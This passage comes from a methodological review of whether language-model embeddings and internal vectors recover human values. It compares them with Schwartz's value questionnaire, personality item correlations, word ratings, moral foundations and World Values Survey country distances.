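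Evidence from larger models comes mostly from their answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) assigned models political personas and gave them the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with an economic and a social axis. All models with at least 70 billion parameters moved towards the left-libertarian quadrant when told to, while some smaller ones gave mixed economic answers. GPT-5.1 showed a similar pattern in an exploratory test.

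*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that more detailed personas helped larger models reach the extremes of the economic axis but didn't help models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. The models were much less consistent when a persona combined left-wing economics with authoritarian social views. They generally moved left on economic questions but usually did no better than chance at moving toward authoritarian positions on social ones. Refusals don't explain this failure, because the models almost never refused to answer.

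Larger models may therefore have richer political representations, but their answers can't show where that information lies or whether a linear probe could recover it. The within-party correlations of 0.65 to 0.84 from prompting suggest that probes on larger models could also improve on the 0.4 implied for Llama-2. Part of any improvement might come from better recall of individual politicians. A test on people the model can't recognise, using only what they wrote, would show how much of the improvement doesn't depend on recall.

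## Embeddings of values questionnaires and of countries

A values questionnaire avoids the problem of fame because its statements name nobody. Tens of thousands of ordinary people have rated the statements, so researchers know which ones the same people tend to endorse. If an encoder that never trained on those ratings places those statements close together, its distances follow preference similarity, at least for that questionnaire. The strongest result of this kind is in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025), which compared embeddings with Schwartz's circle of values.

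### Schwartz's 57 statements

The Revised Portrait Value Questionnaire contains 57 short descriptions of a person, such as "It is important to him/her to have a good time". Respondents say how similar they are to each person, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Three statements measure each of 19 values, and the average of the three answers is the respondent's score. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, which uses the Polish version, groups the 19 values under four broader ones:

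| Broad value | Narrower values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thought, action), stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power (dominance, resources), face |
| Conservation | Security (personal, societal), conformity (rules, interpersonal), tradition, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (caring, dependability), universalism (concern, nature, tolerance) |

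Openness to change lies opposite conservation on the circle, and self-enhancement lies opposite self-transcendence. The human data come from *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022), which analysed answers from 53,472 people to 32 language versions of the questionnaire. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of the groups.

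### From statements to a map

Survey answers and embeddings have the same form. In a survey, each statement has a list of ratings, one per respondent. In an embedding, each statement has a list of coordinates. Pellert and colleagues therefore analysed the coordinates much as psychologists analyse the ratings:

1. Embed each of the 57 statements, and average the versions with male and female pronouns.
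2. Average all 57 embeddings and subtract the result from each one.
3. Average the three statements for each value, which leaves 19 vectors.
4. Correlate each pair of vectors across their coordinates, which gives 171 similarities.
5. Place the 19 values on a plane so that less similar pairs lie farther apart. This technique is called multidimensional scaling.

The method, called SQuID, differs from earlier work in its second step, which subtracts the average embedding. As in whitening, this removes what all the embeddings share, which would otherwise hide the negative correlations between opposite values on Schwartz's circle.

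### Why subtracting the average creates negative similarities

The second step produces negative similarities whatever the statements are about. Let c₁ to cₙ be the embeddings after the subtraction. They add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

0 = ‖Σᵢ cᵢ‖² = Σᵢ ‖cᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ cᵢ · cⱼ

The first sum on the right is positive unless all the embeddings are identical, so the second must be negative. If all n vectors have length ℓ, the first sum is nℓ². The second contains n(n − 1) products, each equal to ℓ² times a cosine. Therefore

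mean cosine = −nℓ² / [n(n − 1)ℓ²] = −1/(n − 1)

For 57 statements, the average similarity is −1/56, or about −0.018. The 19 value vectors also add up to zero, so their average similarity is about −1/18, or −0.056. These figures are approximate for real embeddings, whose lengths differ. Any 57 sentences, even ones unrelated to values, would also have a negative average similarity after this step.

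Pellert and colleagues ran a check that illustrates this. They replaced the embeddings with random numbers, applied the subtraction and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the statements for one value go together. For k statements with equal variances and an average correlation of r,

α = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With k = 3 and r = −0.018, α is −0.056. The average for the random vectors was −0.05.

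A wider range of similarities is therefore not evidence that an encoder captures values. Pellert and colleagues applied SQuID to three personality questionnaires and found that it widened the range by an average of 148 to 262 percent. They take this as a sign that the method generalises, but they report no comparison with people's answers to those questionnaires. The table shows the range for IPIP, one of the three questionnaires, and how closely each encoder's map of values matched the human map, where 1 is a perfect match.

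| Encoder | Range before | Range after | Match, first axis | Match, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gemini | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Jina | 0.66 | 1.30 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| KaLM | 0.14 | 1.19 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| mpnet-personality | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

The two encoders with the narrowest final ranges produced the best maps, but this comparison is rough because the ranges and the matches come from different questionnaires.

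The subtraction is reasonable, and psychologists do the same with people's answers. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* subtracted each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings, because some people rate everything highly. In a table with a row for each statement and a column for each respondent, this subtracts the column averages. SQuID also subtracts column averages, but its columns are embedding coordinates. The negative average can't by itself produce a match with human data, because lowering all 171 similarities by the same amount wouldn't change their correlation with the human figures.

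### The match with human answers

The 171 similarities from Linq-Embed-Mistral, the best of the five encoders, had a correlation of 0.74 with the correlations in people's answers, so they explained 55 percent of the variance. Pellert and colleagues give an interval of 0.66 to 0.80, which is what the standard formula gives for 171 independent pairs. But each value appears in 18 of the pairs, so the true uncertainty is greater.

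They then rotated and flipped the encoder's map to fit the human map as closely as possible. The congruence (the cosine between the two lists of positions along an axis) was 0.88 for the first axis and 0.82 for the second. By the convention they cite, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, so the second axis falls slightly short. Random configurations aligned in the same way almost never matched as well. The encoder's map puts universalism roughly opposite power, and self-direction opposite conformity. It places stimulation closer to hedonism than people's answers do.

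A baseline helps interpret the 0.74, as the party label does for politicians. Suppose the 19 values are evenly spaced around a circle, and the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. A label that records only whether two values belong to the same broad group would correlate at 0.61 with the human data. A label that also distinguishes neighbouring groups from opposite ones would reach 0.76. Real answers don't form a perfect circle, so these labels would probably do worse on them, and the encoder had no labels to work from. Still, an encoder could reach 0.74 by recovering the four broad groups and little of the order within them.

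The three statements for each value were also slightly more consistent with each other in the embeddings than in people's answers, with an average alpha of 0.77 compared with 0.70. Some of the highest figures were for values with a distinct subject, such as nature (0.92, compared with 0.83 in people's answers) and societal security (0.91, compared with 0.77). In an embedding, a high alpha means that the three statements have similar wording or content. It doesn't measure whether a person who agrees with one will agree with the others.

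### How much the match proves

Schwartz and his colleagues wrote the statements to express the theory, then refined the questionnaire over decades using people's answers. This process favours statements whose wording and answers fit the same categories. An encoder may therefore recover those categories from the wording without capturing anything else about how people differ. Feng, Mohd Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, make this point about questionnaires in general. They cite research in which the text and the answers produced similar structures, but the one based on answers was more strongly related to people's diagnostic histories.

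Repeated phrases don't fully explain why the embeddings of questionnaire items form the expected groups. Feng and colleagues had a language model write 30 paraphrases of each item in three questionnaires, without the questionnaires' stock phrases, and averaged the paraphrases' embeddings for each item. The expected groups were still recognisable. However, a paraphrase keeps the meaning that the item's author intended, so this test can't show whether the groups reflect the respondents' values or only the author's categories.

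In their main experiment, they used the wording of the items to form expectations about which items belong together, then updated these expectations with answers from 50 people. The estimates were as precise as those from a conventional analysis of 70 to 82 people. Using the wording thus improved precision about as much as adding 20 to 32 respondents, which is useful for a small survey but negligible for one with thousands of people.

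The correlation of 0.74 compares different values with each other, so it reflects more than which statements belong to which value. Only people's answers can establish that those who want power tend to care less about nature. But an encoder that responded only to subject would also place power and nature far apart, because they are different subjects. Every statement in the questionnaire describes something a person finds important, and none rejects a value, so the encoder never has to separate a statement from its opposite in nearly the same words. On political opinions, encoders did worst at this task.

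The human figures also combine 49 groups. Suppose achievement and tradition correlate at 0.4 in half of the groups and at −0.4 in the other half. The average is zero, so an encoder that gave the two values a similarity of zero would match the combined data perfectly but every group badly. Differences between countries have caused problems for this family of questionnaires before. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* recounts that researchers using an earlier version with 21 statements had to merge some neighbouring values and could distinguish only seven across countries. Even then, they could not be confident that country averages were comparable. Pellert and colleagues suggest comparing an encoder's map with each country's map to see which country's values it resembles most.

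The encoders may also have been trained on the questionnaire, which is freely available online, and on articles that explain the theory. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it matters much. They gave the encoders only the questionnaire's ordinary instructions or no prompt at all, so nothing indicated that the aim was to reconstruct Schwartz's circle. They add that their best encoder has a moderate 7 billion parameters and does well on many other tasks. These points make direct recall of the theory less likely, but the training data could affect the embeddings even without a prompt that states the aim. If the training texts often discuss power and achievement together, the embeddings of statements about them may be closer for that reason alone. A better test would use new statements, written after the encoder was trained and rated by new respondents.

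Pellert and colleagues suggest that the unexplained 45 percent of variance may arise because wording and answers measure different things, because human answers contain noise, or because the training texts are biased. With over 50,000 respondents, sampling error can explain very little, but unreliable scales could explain more. Alpha, a measure of reliability, is 0.83 for nature in the human data, 0.80 for tradition and only 0.47 for humility. A true correlation of −0.5 would appear as −0.41 between nature and tradition, but as −0.31 between nature and humility, according to the usual correction formula. Such distortions would lower the match with the human data even for an encoder that placed every value correctly.

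### Encoders trained on people's answers

Researchers can train an encoder on people's answers rather than rely on wording alone to predict which answers go together. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco, 2025) describes how Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata did this with 200,000 pairs of personality items. Their encoder, mpnet-personality, learned to predict the size of each correlation but not its sign. Training this way treats a correlation of −0.6 like one of 0.6, so it moves opposite items closer together. This may be why mpnet-personality matched Schwartz's circle poorly, though it was also the smallest of the five encoders and had trained only on personality items.

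In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan (2025) trained a model to predict the sign of correlations between questionnaire items as well as their size. They started from all-mpnet-base-v2, which gave "I am the life of the party" a similarity of 0.32 with "I make friends easily" and 0.35 with the opposing item "I keep in the background". To separate opposing statements, they first trained it on sentence pairs labelled as entailment or contradiction, using the negative of the original similarity as the target for each contradictory pair. They then trained it on 74,339 correlations from surveys.

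The encoder's predictions for pairs of items were registered before the answers used to test them were collected. The encoder therefore could not have seen those answers, though it may have seen the items, which came from published questionnaires. Across 30,135 pairs of items, the predictions correlated at 0.59 with the correlations in people's answers, after adjustment for sampling error, compared with 0.33 for the untrained encoder. For pairs of scales, which combine several items, the correlations without this adjustment were 0.83 for the trained encoder and 0.50 for the untrained one.

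Accuracy depended heavily on the subject. Without adjustment, it was 0.75 among items about work but only 0.34 among items about attitudes, the subject closest to political opinions. Hommel and Arslan point out that attitude items correlate less with each other, so there is less variation to predict. On average, errors on attitude items were middling in size compared with errors on other subjects.

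### Reverse-worded items

Many questionnaires include reverse-worded items, such as "I keep in the background" in a measure of extraversion. Hommel and Arslan's training reduced but didn't eliminate the problem with these items. Their encoder got the sign wrong for 19 percent of the correlations it predicted to be positive and 16 percent of those it predicted to be negative. Correcting every wrong sign by hand would raise the unadjusted correlation with people's answers from 0.57 to 0.68.

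A newer and much larger encoder still has the problem. *semanticfa* (2026) compares embeddings of 50 personality items from Qwen3-Embedding-8B with 874,434 people's answers to those items. Across all 1,225 pairs of items, embedding similarity correlated at 0.46 with the correlations between people's answers. Pairs that measured the same trait in the same direction had an average similarity of 0.71. Pairs that measured the same trait in opposite directions averaged only 0.12 lower, although people who agree with one item should tend to reject the other.

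When people rate reverse-worded items on a six-point scale, the analyst subtracts each rating from 7, so a 2 becomes a 5. Pellert and colleagues note that nobody knows a comparable way to reverse an embedding. Changing the sign of every coordinate in a reverse-worded item's embedding works only if the encoder has already placed that item and the ordinary item on opposite sides of the origin. If their similarity is 0.59, the change makes it −0.59, and two items that measure the same trait look like opposites. Pellert and colleagues suggest averaging the embeddings of the ordinary and reverse-worded items separately, then subtracting each average from the embeddings in its group. This would remove what the reverse-worded items have in common, but it wouldn't reverse them.

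### Word ratings and embedding directions

Ratings of single words offer another comparison between embeddings and human judgment. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on scales such as kind to cruel. For each scale, they constructed a direction among the vectors that a language model assigns to single tokens before any processing:

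d = (1/N) Σⱼ (aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻) / ‖aⱼ⁺ − aⱼ⁻‖

Here aⱼ⁺ and aⱼ⁻ are the vectors of a pair of opposites, such as "kind" and "cruel", and N is 10. Averaging over ten pairs reduces the influence of any one pair's peculiarities. A word's score on the scale is the cosine between its vector and d.

Across 301 words, these scores had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.7 with people's average ratings, depending on which of the 28 scales was used. Three principal components accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the variation in the scores and resembled the three that psychologists have long found in human ratings: good versus bad, strong versus weak, and active versus passive. Whitening the vectors, which had helped match distances between German parties, lowered the average correlation with people's ratings by about 20 percent. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that whitening removes correlations that people's ratings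 depend on. For instance, people tend to rate soft things as kind.

The result shows that opposites can define meaningful directions, but it concerns associations that people largely share. The survey also had a liberal-to-conservative scale, which Kozlowski and colleagues dropped because the ratings varied too much for reliable estimates. The ratings may have varied because people disagree about which words are liberal and which are conservative. If so, an average rating is a poor target, since a single direction can't reproduce two groups' conflicting associations.

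### Moral foundations and individual respondents

A similar test could use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Hommel and Arslan included it among their test questionnaires but report results for broad domains rather than for the moral items alone. No published study seems to have compared ordinary embeddings of these items with people's answers the way Pellert and colleagues did for Schwartz's values.

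*Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports the correlations between moral foundations that such a test would have to match, based on answers from 1,282 Norwegians. Care and fairness correlate at 0.61, and loyalty, authority and purity correlate with each other at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two groups range from 0.08 to 0.37. All ten correlations are positive, but applying SQuID would make the average embedding similarity among the five foundations about −1/4. The ten similarities could still fall in the same order as the correlations, but their signs would often differ.

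All these comparisons use correlations across many people, which don't show where any one person stands. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the personality answers of 816 people and had the models answer nine other questionnaires as each person would. They report that the correlations between scales in the models' answers explained over 89 percent of the variance in the correlations in people's own answers, far more than similarity of meaning did. This suggests that language models contain information about which traits go together that the distance between two items doesn't capture. But a model could reproduce these correlations and still predict many individuals badly.

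Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested predictions of individuals' answers, using Lithuanian employees' responses to 68 questions about work. They gave 14 models a profile of each of 100 employees, with details such as age, education and position, and each model returned a probability for every point on the rating scale. All 14 predicted the answers less accurately than a method that used only how often other respondents gave each answer. The profiles partly explain this result, since a regression trained on them improved on those frequencies by only 1.0 percent.

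A person's own words should reveal more about their values than their age or job does. The most direct evidence on embeddings of people's own words still comes from the abortion and chatbot surveys that Blair and colleagues used. In those surveys, raw cosine similarity matched individual ratings only loosely.

### Distances between countries

Researchers have also compared the vectors that language models produce for countries with the values that people in those countries report. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) used 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, such as a guest handing a wrapped present to a host. Each prompt named the country and asked what the person should do. The researchers recorded the model's internal vector at the last token of each prompt, averaged these vectors for each country, and subtracted the average of all 75 countries, the same kind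 of subtraction as in SQuID. They then measured the cosine distance between each pair of countries.

The human data come from the latest wave of the World Values Survey, which covers 43 of the countries. Each country's profile combines its average answers to 33 questions with its positions on the two Inglehart-Welzel axes. The table shows rank correlations between model distances and survey distances over 903 pairs of countries.

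| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen in advance | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Same layer, geography removed | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Layer with the highest correlation | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Neighbouring countries often have similar values, so geography serves as a baseline. The physical distance between two countries had a correlation of 0.25 with the survey distances, and being in different world regions had a correlation of 0.28. At the layers chosen in advance, Gemma did no better than the regional label, Llama did only slightly better, and Qwen's correlation was nearly twice as high.

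To control for geography, Arif and colleagues ranked all the distances and used physical distance, region and subregion to predict both the model's ranks and the survey's. They then correlated the variation that these predictions didn't explain. The remaining correlations were clearly above zero, so geography alone doesn't explain the match between the models and the survey. But countries can also resemble each other because they share a language, religion or level of wealth. The analysis doesn't control for these factors, which affect both people's values and what writers say about a country.

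The situations may also contribute to the match, because Arif and colleagues derived them from a separate cultural profile for each country, so two countries with similar profiles also have similar prompts. The survey comparison uses only prompts that name the country. Repeating it with the same situations but without country names would show how much of the match comes from the situations.

The three models' distances between countries correlated much more strongly with each other than with the survey's distances. Over all 2,775 pairs of the 75 countries, the correlations between models were 0.70 to 0.86. Arif and colleagues think this shared arrangement probably reflects how the models' training texts describe countries, and a country's reputation can differ from what its residents tell an interviewer. Like the Inglehart-Welzel map, the comparison uses national averages, which leave out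 differences within a country.

Arif and colleagues also measured how far the vector moved when they added a country's name to a prompt. In all three models, it moved least for the United States, at 52 to 73 percent of the average distance for countries outside the English-speaking group. The vector for a prompt that names no country is thus closest to the one for the United States. People who respond to a consultation rarely mention which country they live in, so a model may embed their opinions as if they lived in the United States.
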